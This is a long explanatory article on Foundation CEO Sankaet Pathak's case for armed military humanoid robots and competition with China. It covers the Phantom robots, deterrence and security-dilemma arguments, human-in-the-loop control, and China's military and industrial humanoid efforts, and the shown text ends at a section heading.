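# Sankaet Pathak on military humanoid robots and competition with China

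## Who Sankaet Pathak is and what Foundation builds

Sankaet Pathak is the co-founder and chief executive of Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots. A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, and is designed to work in places built for people. Foundation makes a humanoid called Phantom for factories and the US military, and Pathak expects some Phantoms to carry weapons. In 2025, NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* described Foundation as breaking with major robotics companies that had pledged not to arm their robots.

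Pathak also argues in public for military humanoids in general. He says that China is pursuing the technology, that the United States has to keep up, and that a large robot force built at home would deter war. He appeals in part to the defense industrial base, the companies, factories, workers and suppliers that make a country's military equipment, which Foundation wants to join. Pathak would profit if Washington took his advice, so it makes sense to look at the company alongside the argument.

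### From banking software to robots

Pathak studied electrical engineering in graduate school and worked in finance before robotics. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an early 2025 interview with Jan-Erik Asplund for the research firm Sacra, Pathak recalled wanting to start a hardware company a decade earlier but finding that investors would fund only software. He instead started Synapse, a software company that sold "banking as a service". Its programs connected consumer finance apps to the banks that held the money, so an app could offer accounts without being a bank itself.

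Synapse filed for bankruptcy in 2024. Faisal (2026) reports in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* that the collapse left more than 100,000 customers unable to access $265 million held at partner banks. In April 2026, Semafor reported that creditors and users were still fighting for millions of dollars.

The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* dates Foundation's founding to April of the same year, 2024, and names two co-founders besides Pathak. Arjun Sethi is chief executive of Tribe Capital, the venture firm that led Foundation's $11 million first funding round. Mike LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps and had already co-founded another robotics company, Cobalt. In June 2024, CNBC reported that Foundation had told investors in its marketing materials that General Motors had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million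 order. General Motors denied both claims, and LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" that the materials existed.

Pathak is the only one of the three founders still at Foundation. Sethi has left, and the company dismissed LeBlanc "for cause" in November 2026. LeBlanc denies the accusations and is suing both the company and Pathak, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). No court has ruled on either side's claims.

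Foundation had a working robot unusually soon, mainly because it bought much of the technology, as Pathak explained in November 2025 in *Terminator?*, an episode of John Koetsier's TechFirst podcast. It bought an AI research laboratory in Munich that had worked on getting a single robot to do many tasks and getting many robots to work at once. It also bought a hardware company, Boardwalk Robotics, which supplied the actuators, the motor-and-gearbox units that move a robot's joints. Foundation then hired engineers from Tesla, Boston Dynamics, SpaceX and the humanoid maker 1X. By January 2025 it had a working upper body, and by that November it had a walking robot, with two units at work in a car plant. Boardwalk also had military research contracts, so buying it made Foundation a Pentagon contractor, although the start-up had no defense record of its own.

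### The Phantom robots

The first model, the Phantom MK-1, dates from 2025. It stands 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 metres) tall and weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its official payload is 44 pounds (20 kilograms), though Pathak told Koetsier that it can carry twice as much. The Next Web gives its walking speed as 1.7 metres per second, a brisk human walk, and its price as roughly $150,000, or $100,000 a year on lease. It navigates with eight cameras and has no lidar, the laser scanner that many mobile robots use to measure distance.

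Pathak's main technical boast is about the robot's actuators, which are "back-drivable". If a person pushes against the robot's arm, the gearbox turns backwards and the arm gives way. A standard industrial joint resists the push unless an added sensor detects the obstruction and reverses the motor. Pathak says that Foundation's gearboxes run at over 95% efficiency, against 40 to 45% for standard industrial ones, so they waste less power as heat and wear out more slowly. They are also less precise, because a low-friction joint is harder to stop at an exact point and has a little play in it. Phantom therefore has to correct its aim by camera, much as people do by eye.

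Pathak also says low heat is why the robots in the car plant could work three shifts a day. But those robots stood in a small work cell and drew power from a cable, so their record is evidence about the joints and very little evidence of how long a Phantom would last on a battery outdoors.

The hands were a weaker point. As of late 2025, they had about 12 degrees of freedom, or separate ways of moving. They could open and close, which is enough to pick up a large car part, but could not spread the fingers or move each one independently. Pathak promised a second hand design, worked by tendons from motors in the forearm, and called it the last piece of hardware still to perfect. According to *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, Humanoid Guide's summary of BBC reporting, it is still unclear whether Foundation can make a hand that handles a weapon designed for people.

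A Phantom runs partly by itself and partly under remote control. Pathak described two layers of software to Asplund. A language model, of the kind behind chatbots, turns an instruction like "bring me something healthy to eat" into steps such as finding the apple, picking it up, and putting it on the table. A second program, the action model, turns each step into movements of the arms and legs. Foundation could adapt an existing open model for the language layer but had to build the action model itself. When the software makes a mistake, a person takes over remotely, and the company uses the recording to train the next version. Pathak does not think full remote control can work at scale, because it would need one operator per robot per shift, or 30,000 operators for 10,000 robots working three shifts.

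Pathak sets a different limit for military use. The robots would be "autonomous on how, but not on what", as drones are now. The machine works out how to move, and a person decides where it goes and what it shoots at. This is a version of what arms-control specialists call a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force. The Next Web sees a tension between that promise and Foundation's stated aim of reducing remote operation over time. The two are compatible in principle, since a robot can walk unaided and still wait for permission to fire. But the training process pushes towards less human involvement, so the company or its customer would have to make a deliberate choice to keep firing under human control.

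Foundation launched its second model, the MK-2, in November 2026. The changes address the MK-1's known faults, which InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) lists as short battery life, poor protection from moisture and dust, and an inability to carry heavy loads. The MK-2 is protected against rain and dust, and Pathak says a simpler design has halved the cost of parts. According to a December press release from Foundation, the robot is 6 feet tall, weighs about 195 pounds (88 kilograms) and has a sustained payload of 200 pounds (91 kilograms). If those figures are accurate, the MK-2 can carry slightly more than its own weight, while the official figure for the MK-1 was a quarter of its weight.

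The battery is harder to judge. Foundation planned larger packs for the MK-2 and has talked about a running time of six hours. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, called that "very impressive" if the company can deliver it. Griffin knows the field well, but his institute is a research partner of Boardwalk, Foundation's subsidiary.

All the MK-2 numbers come from the company, and the robot is not yet in regular production; early manufacturing is due to start in 2027. The software is further behind. InternetUA said a new control system, Cortex II, was arriving with the robot and could learn some operations from as few as 60 human demonstrations. Two weeks later, Foundation Future Industries was still presenting Cortex II as the next step, which "turns a strong machine into a capable worker".

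### From car parts to breaching buildings

Pathak says Foundation's interest in military robots grew out of an interest in other planets. The company takes its name from Isaac Asimov's novels, and its published master plan is to build Phantom, sell it in large numbers, have thousands of robots construct a base in Antarctica, and then build a city on the moon. Armed forces build, maintain and guard infrastructure in remote places, as robots on Mars would have to do. *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025) reported that Pathak described the same connection to Newsweek in November 2025.

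Pathak told Asplund that Foundation originally planned to work only on defense. When the company began talking to the Defense Department, he said, it found that every early use officials had in mind was maintenance or logistics. Factories need the same work done, so Foundation decided to be "dual-use", a term for technology suited to both civilian and military work.

Pathak and a co-founder toured factories and asked managers which jobs they could not keep filled; at some companies the entire workforce turned over within one or two years. Foundation's pitch was that a humanoid could fill a vacant place on the line without the 12 to 18 months of rebuilding that conventional automation often requires. The robot would need two hands to lift something like a car bumper, and legs because wheeled robots turn too slowly in crowded spaces. The first robots were to go to a car maker. In June 2025,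 theCUBE's *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries* (2025) still described the company's mission as "infinite labor", aimed at repetitive factory work.

By that autumn, Pathak's pitch included weapons. He started with dull military jobs when he spoke to Koetsier, such as inspecting drones, then turned to the soldier who is the first body into an unknown building. He argued that commanders who will not risk that soldier can only destroy the building from the air and kill everyone in it, whereas a humanoid could go in and pursue one particular person. The robot would have to be armed, he said, because an enemy has no reason to show himself to a harmless machine: "you have to be first body in and deadly." Foundation was then arranging its first pilot project for operations of this kind. The argument depends heavily on whether the robot, or the person guiding it, can tell a fighter from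 a bystander in an unfamiliar room. If neither can, the gain in precision over an air strike shrinks, although the soldier is still spared.

Assembly Magazine (December 2025) quoted Pathak as saying that pretending robots need no weapons only "sounds virtuous". Two months later, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026), Foundation was discussing a wider military role for its robots, possibly an armed one, with officials tied to President Trump. The US pilot is more limited. In Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a repost of a BBC article from June 2026, Pathak explains that the pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them.

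Pathak told Koetsier that the military was of interest "from the very beginning". But in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), an unnamed former employee describes a turn towards defense over the course of 2025 that surprised some of the staff and led at least two to quit. "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said of the move into weaponry.

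The best evidence for Pathak's version is the Sacra interview, which took place before Foundation had delivered a robot and already describes defense as the first idea. But it supports a narrower claim than Pathak's, because the military work discussed then was maintenance and logistics, while the former employee objected to weapons. Both accounts can be true, since the company wanted military customers early on and started promoting armed robots in 2025, after people had joined to build something else. The former employee is a single anonymous source, which is weak evidence of how the staff as a whole felt.

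The emphasis has since changed again. In December 2026, with Foundation Future Industries short of cash, Pathak described its mission as building "the best heavy industrial robots in the world", and the company listed mines, ports, construction sites and production lines as the places where the MK-2 would work. The same announcement introduced two new advisers on defense strategy.

### Eric Trump's role

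Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. In April 2026 he appeared with Pathak on Fox Business to promote the company's reported $24 million in Pentagon contracts. The Next Web reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". Eric Trump made his case for the company on Fox by saying, "We have to win robotics in the United States of America," as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*. That is a reason for the government to buy American robots, but it does not address Warren's complaint about buying them from a company in which the president's son has a stake.

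The roles alone make the conflict of interest clear, but not whether the connection won Foundation any money. For part of the contract total, it probably didn't. Some of the awards, including one from the Air Force worth about $1.8 million, came with Boardwalk, which Foundation bought in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Warren's concern applies more strongly to future contracts, since the current administration would decide on any large order for Phantoms.

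## Pathak's case for matching China, and the fear of an arms race

Pathak has made the case about China in a string of interviews since 2025.

### China, the land gap and the refusal to arm robots

In November 2025, Pathak told Koetsier that China and Russia "are pursuing" humanoids for their armed forces, but gave no examples. By March 2026, Pathak had made the stronger claim that a humanoid-soldier arms race was "already happening", in a TIME article that appears in The Independent's *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026).

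Later reports show that China is interested in military humanoids, but they are weaker evidence of an arms race, in which each side builds in response to the other. The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026) describes Chinese military researchers modelling humanoids in an urban assault force. Sruti (2026), in *Robot Soldiers In The Making?*, reported in December that China had revealed a humanoid designed for reconnaissance and combat engineering.

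In 2025, Pathak told NewsNation that the United States and China were "neck to neck" in humanoid research and development but that the US lagged in manufacturing capacity. Sales figures support the manufacturing claim. According to Vision of Humanity, Chinese firms took close to 90% of the world market for humanoids in 2025, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. In April 2026, in Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, Pathak said that China was making progress both in the air and on land, that the US was still competitive in the air, and that Foundation's contract would improve American readiness on the ground. "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it," Pathak said. A gap on land is a reason to buy land robots, but they could just as well run on wheels or tracks.

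Pathak argues that if rivals are arming robots, an American company does no good by refusing to. He told Assembly Magazine that refusing only "sounds virtuous". Most of the industry's big names had taken the opposite view to Foundation's. According to eWeek, six robot makers led by Boston Dynamics signed an open letter in 2022 promising not to weaponize their machines, saying that doing so would create "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues".

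In February 2026 Mike LeBlanc, then still at Foundation, said of using robots in combat, "I promise you there's no moral debate going on in China." That is too sweeping, since one of the six companies that signed the letter was Unitree, a Chinese firm and one of the world's two largest makers of humanoids. But Pathak is right on the narrower point that a company's promise doesn't bind the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and that American firms cannot keep robots out of the PLA by refusing to sell them to the Pentagon. LeBlanc also said that other companies' reluctance had given Foundation "a clear path to deliver", which is a commercial reason to break with the pledge and would apply whatever China did.

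David DeCosse, who has studied the ethics of war at Santa Clara University, rejects the idea that America must arm robots because others will, and calls it "a race to the bottom". He worries mainly that human responsibility for a death becomes weaker when a robot does the killing, even if people programmed the robot. This objection would apply even if China were far ahead, so evidence about China's programme cannot refute it.

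### Cheap drones and a $300,000 robot

Pathak's economic argument comes from the war in Ukraine. "We are spending $100,000 for every $1,000 they're spending," Pathak told Koetsier, who took this to mean firing a $100,000 missile at a drone worth $1,000 to $5,000. A country that keeps doing so can lose by running out of money. Pathak concludes that the US military needs smarter, cheaper and more precise tools.

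The disparity is real, but it is an air defense problem, and Phantom would not fix it by doing the jobs Pathak usually describes, such as moving supplies and entering buildings. On the ground, a Phantom is more likely to be the drone's target. Simplify's *Chief Designer*, a page on a jobs site, lists the defense version at $300,000. Because that is a weak source, the table also uses the MK-1's rough purchase price of $150,000 and the price of under $20,000 that Pathak expects once Foundation has built half a million robots.

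| Price of one robot | Cost compared with a $1,000 drone | Cost compared with a $5,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 300 to 1 | 60 to 1 |
| $150,000 | 150 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| $20,000 | 20 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

At either of the first two prices, losing a robot to a $1,000 drone would be a worse exchange than the one Pathak complains about. Even if drones cost $5,000 each, an attacker could use 60 of them to destroy one $300,000 robot and spend no more than its owner lost.

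This comparison slightly understates the robot's value because, unlike a missile, a robot can survive its mission. A $300,000 Phantom that survived 30 missions would cost $10,000 per mission, before repairs. But Foundation has little evidence of how long one would last under fire. The two it sent to Ukraine in 2026 were for trials in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, according to InternetUA.

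The better reason to spend the money is that the robot replaces a soldier who might die. That argument is strong, and it would hold even if robots made war more expensive. The cost argument fails at current prices and looks doubtful even at $20,000.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Pathak's argument relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing an opponent that it would fail or bring too many losses. He told Koetsier that if the US military had 100,000 robots and could show that they worked, it would "end a lot of wars before they start". His model is mutually assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other. Pathak said nuclear weapons "toned down the kind of force we fight with" and that robots could do the same for conventional forces. LeBlanc has similarly predicted that huge humanoid armies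 would cancel each other out.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of attack put different things at risk. A country that starts a nuclear war risks its own cities, even if it strikes first, because enough of the other side's weapons would survive to hit back. A country that attacks with robots risks losing the robots. If it lost all 100,000 at $300,000 each, the cost would be $30 billion, a painful sum that a large economy could survive. At Pathak's hoped-for price the loss would be $2 billion, so an attacker would have less to fear from losing its robots as they became cheaper.

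Numbers also matter more with robots than with nuclear weapons. A few hundred warheads that can survive a first strike can deter a rival with thousands, but a country with half as many robots as its rival might lose, so it has good reason to build more. Koetsier raised this problem, suggesting that China would win any future conflict if it could outproduce the US in humanoids. Pathak replied with the nuclear comparison. If that comparison fails, Koetsier's point is serious, because Pathak agrees that the US is behind in manufacturing.

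A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Conventional forces also deter attacks by making them look likely to fail, and robots that could hold ground without tiring would add to that effect. But the robots would have to work, and opponents would have to believe that they did. In September 2026, Tangermann (2026) reported in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that, by Pathak's own count, Foundation had rolled out about ten robots so far.

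Pathak also says that nuclear powers still fight through proxies, so proxy wars could continue even if humanoid robots deter war as nuclear weapons do. The Cold War did not turn into a nuclear war, but millions of people died in Korea and Vietnam. Pathak nevertheless told TIME that "a cold war is genuinely a good thing" because it forces everyone to innovate quickly, and added that both China and America should have humanoid robots. Wanting China to have them is hard to reconcile with Pathak's warnings that Chinese humanoids are a danger America has to match.

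### The security dilemma

An arms race can happen even when neither side wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No world government protects states from one another, and no state can be sure what its neighbours intend, so a cautious state arms itself. Its weapons make the neighbours less safe, whatever its intentions, so they arm in turn. Both sides may end up poorer and in more danger than when they started.

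Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Border forts, for example, cause little alarm because they can't invade. The dilemma is worst when a weapon favours the attacker and looks the same whether its owner plans to attack or defend.

Offensive and defensive humanoids are hard to tell apart. A machine built to use human tools and weapons could carry crates one day and storm a building the next, and a satellite photograph would not show which job it was for. Pathak told NewsNation that the robots would start with reconnaissance and defensive work, and that later versions could take part in offensive operations. A Chinese planner who saw 100,000 Phantoms would have to prepare for the offensive version, and an American planner has the same difficulty with the thousands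 of humanoids coming out of Chinese factories.

It is less clear whether humanoids would make attacking easier. They would if they let an army storm a town without losing soldiers. But The Independent describes front-line troops in Ukraine dug into strongholds and exposed to drones whenever they go outside, and a robot crossing the same open ground would be exposed too. If defenders keep that advantage, an American build-up would threaten China less and put less pressure on it to respond.

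A state can still have good reason to arm. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted an aggressive opponent, which is more likely to attack if a state shows restraint, with a frightened one, which sees an arms build-up as confirming its fears. Pathak assumes an aggressive opponent, and told Fox Business that "a lot of people" want to destroy what exists in America. If that describes the leaders in Beijing, Jervis's reasoning supports matching China. But if they are mainly reacting to Washington, a force of 100,000 robots would speed up the build-up it was supposed to discourage. The existence of a Chinese military humanoid does not show which is true, because either kind of opponent might build one.

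An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *robots are coming to a battlefield near you* warns that talk of a race could lead the US to build AI systems that a democracy should avoid, out of "fear that a foreign state might do what we do not".

### Whether robots would make war more likely

Critics of robot armies also worry about how they would affect the decision to go to war. NextGen Defense contrasts Pathak's claim about 100,000 robots with warnings from unnamed experts that humanoids could make military action more likely. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities, says in The Independent, "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." A government that expects none of its soldiers to die has less to lose politically by fighting.

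The same article imagines a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a US Navy ship to break it would be a bold move. Sending an uncrewed submersible would feel less confrontational, and so would China sinking it. Each step is easier to take because nobody is on board, but the steps could still lead to a war that neither government would have risked if the vessel had carried a crew.

The absence of a crew can also make it easier to back down after shots have been fired. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Backing down would have been much harder if Americans had died. Uncrewed machines may therefore make clashes more common but easier to back down from. It is hard to say which effect would be larger with humanoids,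 especially since a robot sent into a building may kill the people inside, giving their side deaths to avenge.

Pathak replies mostly by discussing how wars are fought, and returns to the idea of sending a humanoid into a building instead of bombing it. Speaking to WIRED in 2026, Pathak hoped to make war "more precise" and reduce collateral damage, and said, "I wish I could end wars, but I don't think I can." Making war more precise is a much smaller and more believable ambition than ending "a lot of wars before they start".

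But precision does not answer Kavanagh's objection, because deaths depend on how many operations governments order as well as how many people each one kills. If a robot raid killed half as many bystanders as an air strike, but governments ordered three times as many raids because they were risking no soldiers, bystander deaths would rise by half. The Gatling gun is a discouraging precedent. Richard Gatling said he invented the rapid-fire gun in the 1860s so that armies could be smaller and fewer men would die, but the machine guns that followed made war far deadlier.

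Pathak also told WIRED that "doomsday scenarios are very, very overblown for humanoids". He may be right about a robot uprising, but Kavanagh's objection would apply even if the robots obeyed every order, because leaders could still become too willing to use them.

### Human control under competitive pressure

Pathak's main safeguard is the rule that robots should be autonomous "on how, but not on what". Foundation repeated a version of this rule when it launched the MK-2 in November 2026. According to InternetUA, the company supports defense uses in which a person makes the final decision on using force, and does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

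The line between "how" and "what" is blurry. Pathak told NewsNation that AI would help flag targets, plot routes and calculate trajectories, while a person decided whether to fire. But flagging a target is already part of deciding what to shoot at, and an operator with only a few seconds to review a screen of flagged targets may do little more than approve the software's selections.

Pathak says the rule would work as it does for drones, but drones in Ukraine show how it can fail. The Independent reports that some AI-powered drones there already assess targets and fire on their own, because Russian jamming cuts the radio link to their operators. A humanoid could lose its link too, particularly in the bunkers and concrete buildings where Foundation wants to send it. If the robot stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link, so its owner has a strong reason to let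 it act without an operator. One alternative is the fibre-optic cable that both sides in Ukraine use to control some drones. It cannot be jammed, but it could easily snag if a humanoid trailed it through doorways and up stairs.

Kavanagh calls this "a slippery slope" because taking people out of the loop is so appealing and neither side in a conflict can see what the other is doing. An army that suspects its enemy's robots can fire without permission will worry about being slower, and it may drop its own rule first, even if the suspicion is wrong.

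American competitors add to the pressure. In a February 2026 test, Scout AI, a company south of San Francisco, gave seven AI agents the last known location of an enemy vehicle, and they found and attacked it with no further human involvement. Colby Adcock, its chief executive, says that such agents can replace the whole "kill chain", the steps from identifying a target to destroying it, and are "way better and faster and smarter". Scout was negotiating Pentagon contracts worth $225 million, more than nine times the total reported for Foundation. If the Pentagon came to prefer such weapons, Foundation would start to lose business because of Pathak's rule.

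The Pentagon might not let a supplier set the rule anyway. On February 28, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the AI company Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of its technology to program weapons that kill without human involvement. The Independent notes that this restriction matched the government's existing protocol, which lets automated systems attack only with human approval, but that the White House refused to be bound by it. The dispute suggests that a promise from Foundation would offer little assurance if official policy changed, though it does not prove that the administration wants robots to fire on their own.

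Several critics therefore want human control written into law. Bonnie Docherty, who lectures at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, thinks the legal and ethical problems outweigh any benefit from humanoid soldiers. Peter Asaro, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects that machines "are not moral or legal agents" and will never understand the ethics of what they do. A treaty could also ease the competitive pressure if countries could check that others were complying.

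UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

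## What China is building, and whether humanoids would matter in war

Pathak's argument depends on two claims: that China is developing humanoids for its armed forces, and that such robots would be useful enough in war for America to need its own. The evidence for the first has become much stronger since Pathak started making it in 2025, but the second is still mostly a forecast.

### Military research in China

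Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications and company documents for a September 2026 report, which Asharq Al-Awsat carried in its English edition. It found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, trying to buy robots and the technology to train them, and studying how humanoids might work alongside troops. It found no evidence that any operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid.

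Most of this work is recent. In 2024, the PLA's leading research university, the National University of Defense Technology, co-hosted a forum with a session on military humanoids. In June 2025, it held a competition in which robots had to slip behind enemy lines, map an area and locate targets. Two months later, researchers at its test centre in Xi'an described how robots might help capture a building. Six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, would join two assault teams and clear the building room by room. The researchers assumed equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would have, when they could fire, or how they would deal with civilians.

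The purchases Reuters found were small. In May 2025, the PLA invited bids to supply one humanoid, including installation and training. A notice that September, with a contact address at the same university, was for a system to help a humanoid perceive and handle objects. Reuters couldn't tell whether anyone had filled either order. In June 2026, the PLA budgeted about $300,000, roughly the listed price of one defense Phantom, for a system to collect and label training data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they could cross. Secret programmes would not appear in public notices, so total spending could be much higher, but these purchases are for research, not for equipping army units.

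In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended, the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, called on researchers to move new technology faster from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants". A year earlier, an article in the same paper had argued that humanoids could progress from supporting combat to "primary combat". In November 2025, Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote more cautiously that humanoids still had problems with movement, perception and intelligence. Wang expected them to "stream onto the battlefield" only after technical breakthroughs and cheaper mass production.

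Arms makers have begun to show their own robots. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, the state-owned company Norinco presented Fuxi, a humanoid for sentry duty, reconnaissance and hazardous work. According to People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), several Fuxis can patrol in formation, and an operator can control one remotely by moving their own body. The aircraft maker AVIC brought an 80-kilogram humanoid to the same conference. According to Feng's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), AVIC staff said that two or three of the robots could load a missile onto a plane, a job that normally takes four to six people. Both accounts come from state media repeating what the manufacturers told them.

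The most warlike robot so far appeared on Chinese state television in early December. 박 (2026), in *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개*, describes an adult-sized humanoid in a helmet and body armour that crouches, crawls and works with three four-legged "robot wolves" on a mock battlefield. Chinese developers have reportedly built separate prototypes for different jobs, including defence against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. It is not known whether any combat unit has received one.

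China released the footage just before its largest air show, which opens in Zhuhai on December 7. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) see the show more as strategic signalling than as a sales event. The footage is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants foreign governments to see than of what its army can do.

Many of these robots need a person to control them. Like Fuxi, the one in the December footage can copy the movements of an operator wearing special controls, according to TGRT Haber's *Çin insansı robot askerini sergiledi! 'Robot kurtlar' ile görev yapabiliyor* (2026). eWeek's *China Unveils 'Real Steel' Combat Robot in High-Tech Military Showcase* describes a PLA robot at a cadet event in Nanjing that repeated its operator's punches and blocks. Remote control avoids the hardest problem in humanoid robotics,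 getting the machine to make sensible decisions by itself. But if Pathak is right that full remote control cannot work at scale, China does not yet have a practical way to field a large robot army either.

Some of the more alarming images are not real. In December 2025, the PLA command responsible for Taiwan released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming the island's defenses. France 24 has debunked other videos said to show a Chinese "robot army".

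Outside experts are also doubtful about what China could do soon. Dean Fankhauser, who runs the humanoid marketplace Robozaps, told the BBC in June 2026 that the idea of China using humanoids effectively in a war over Taiwan today was "fanciful", according to Hiru News. He said this might change in five or ten years. Fankhauser makes money when people buy humanoids, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. Looking at military AI more broadly, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defense experts worried that technical problems would keep the PLA from making full use of AI.

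### China's industrial lead

China's lead in making humanoids is much clearer than any lead in using them for war. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, estimates that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025. Bank of America's research arm estimates that China accounted for about 95% of world shipments that year, slightly above other estimates. Beijing wants more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China targets 10000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end 2026*.

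The market is still small. In 2025 China made about an eighth as many humanoids as the 100,000 that Pathak wants for the US military. Most went to training centres, laboratories, warehouses and factories, where they usually did limited jobs in small trials. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said that humanoids in the country's factories were half as efficient as people.

Chinese robots are also cheaper. MERICS puts the price of Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, compared with roughly €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and at least €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. But the G1 is much weaker. It can carry only two to three kilograms, according to *Humanoid Robots* (2024), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A typical Chinese humanoid costs €36,000 to €62,500, still well below the MK-1's price of roughly $150,000.

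The Chinese government is making it easier for the military to use this industry. In November 2025, the industry ministry announced a 65-member committee to write technical standards for humanoids. In *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, Cheung (2025) identifies members from a research institute of CETC, a state company that supplies the PLA with electronic warfare and command systems, and from three of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities with close ties to military research. Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, sees the committee as an example of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and standards between civilian industry and the armed forces. The standards could, for example, require secure communications or resistance to electromagnetic interference, which would make factory robots easier to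 adapt for military use.

Cheung concludes that the standards process is set to make humanoids "dual-use by design". The membership list alone doesn't prove this, because Cheung names only a handful of people from defense institutes and universities on a committee of 65, and standards bodies often include specialists from many industries. But the list does make the 2022 pledge against arming robots less reassuring. Unitree signed the pledge, and its founder, Wang Xingxing, is now a vice chair of the committee, which includes weapons researchers. Unitree can refuse to arm its own robots and still help write standards that other companies use for military ones.

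The PLA has not relied mainly on new companies for AI so far. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading contractors. If the PLA buys humanoids the same way, Norinco is more likely to supply them than a start-up, although it could still use the civilian industry's parts and engineers.

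### Who depends on whom for parts

China and the United States each depend on foreign suppliers for some humanoid parts. The table shows the main weak points. An actuator may contain both of the first two parts listed.

| Part or tool | Main suppliers | Who is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets, used in electric motors | China | American and European robot makers |
| Precision ball screws, which turn rotation into straight-line motion | Schaeffler of Germany, and THK and NSK of Japan, with 90% of the market between them | Chinese robot makers |
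| Onboard AI computers and software for training robots | Nvidia of the United States | Chinese robot makers |

China has the broadest supply base. MERICS reports that it controls 63% of the key companies that make humanoid components, helped by an electric-car industry that already produces batteries, motors and sensors. But the USCC staff report cited a Chinese analyst's view that the country's robotics companies lagged in precision, durability and reliability. A few months later, Cheung (2025) told the same commission that China still depended on foreign high-end actuators and AI processors. Precision and durability matter more in the field than in a factory, because a robot that breaks down under fire may be impossible to recover.

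Chinese robot makers' dependence on Nvidia gives Washington some leverage. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer, Jetson Thor. American export controls have focused on the more powerful chips used in data centres, but the government could extend them to robot computers. Chinese companies are trying to reduce this risk. Huawei, for example, has worked with the robot maker Leju on a humanoid that uses Huawei's own AI model.

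China has leverage too. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. That month, Elon Musk told Tesla investors that the rules had affected Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be put to military use. A company building robots for the Pentagon could not honestly give that assurance. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that avoiding Chinese suppliers would raise the cost of an Optimus's parts from about $46,000 to $131,000.

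The ranking of countries therefore depends on the part of the robot. A Chinese industry assessment cited by MERICS gave Japan an A for components such as motors, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. It gave American companies an A, ahead of Chinese ones, for computing and data processing and for robot hands. Pathak's remark that the two countries were "neck to neck" in research fairly summarizes that split. But an American research lead doesn't guarantee much. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Unitree had based its best-selling robot dogs on designs the US military had helped fund.

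### What a humanoid could do in battle

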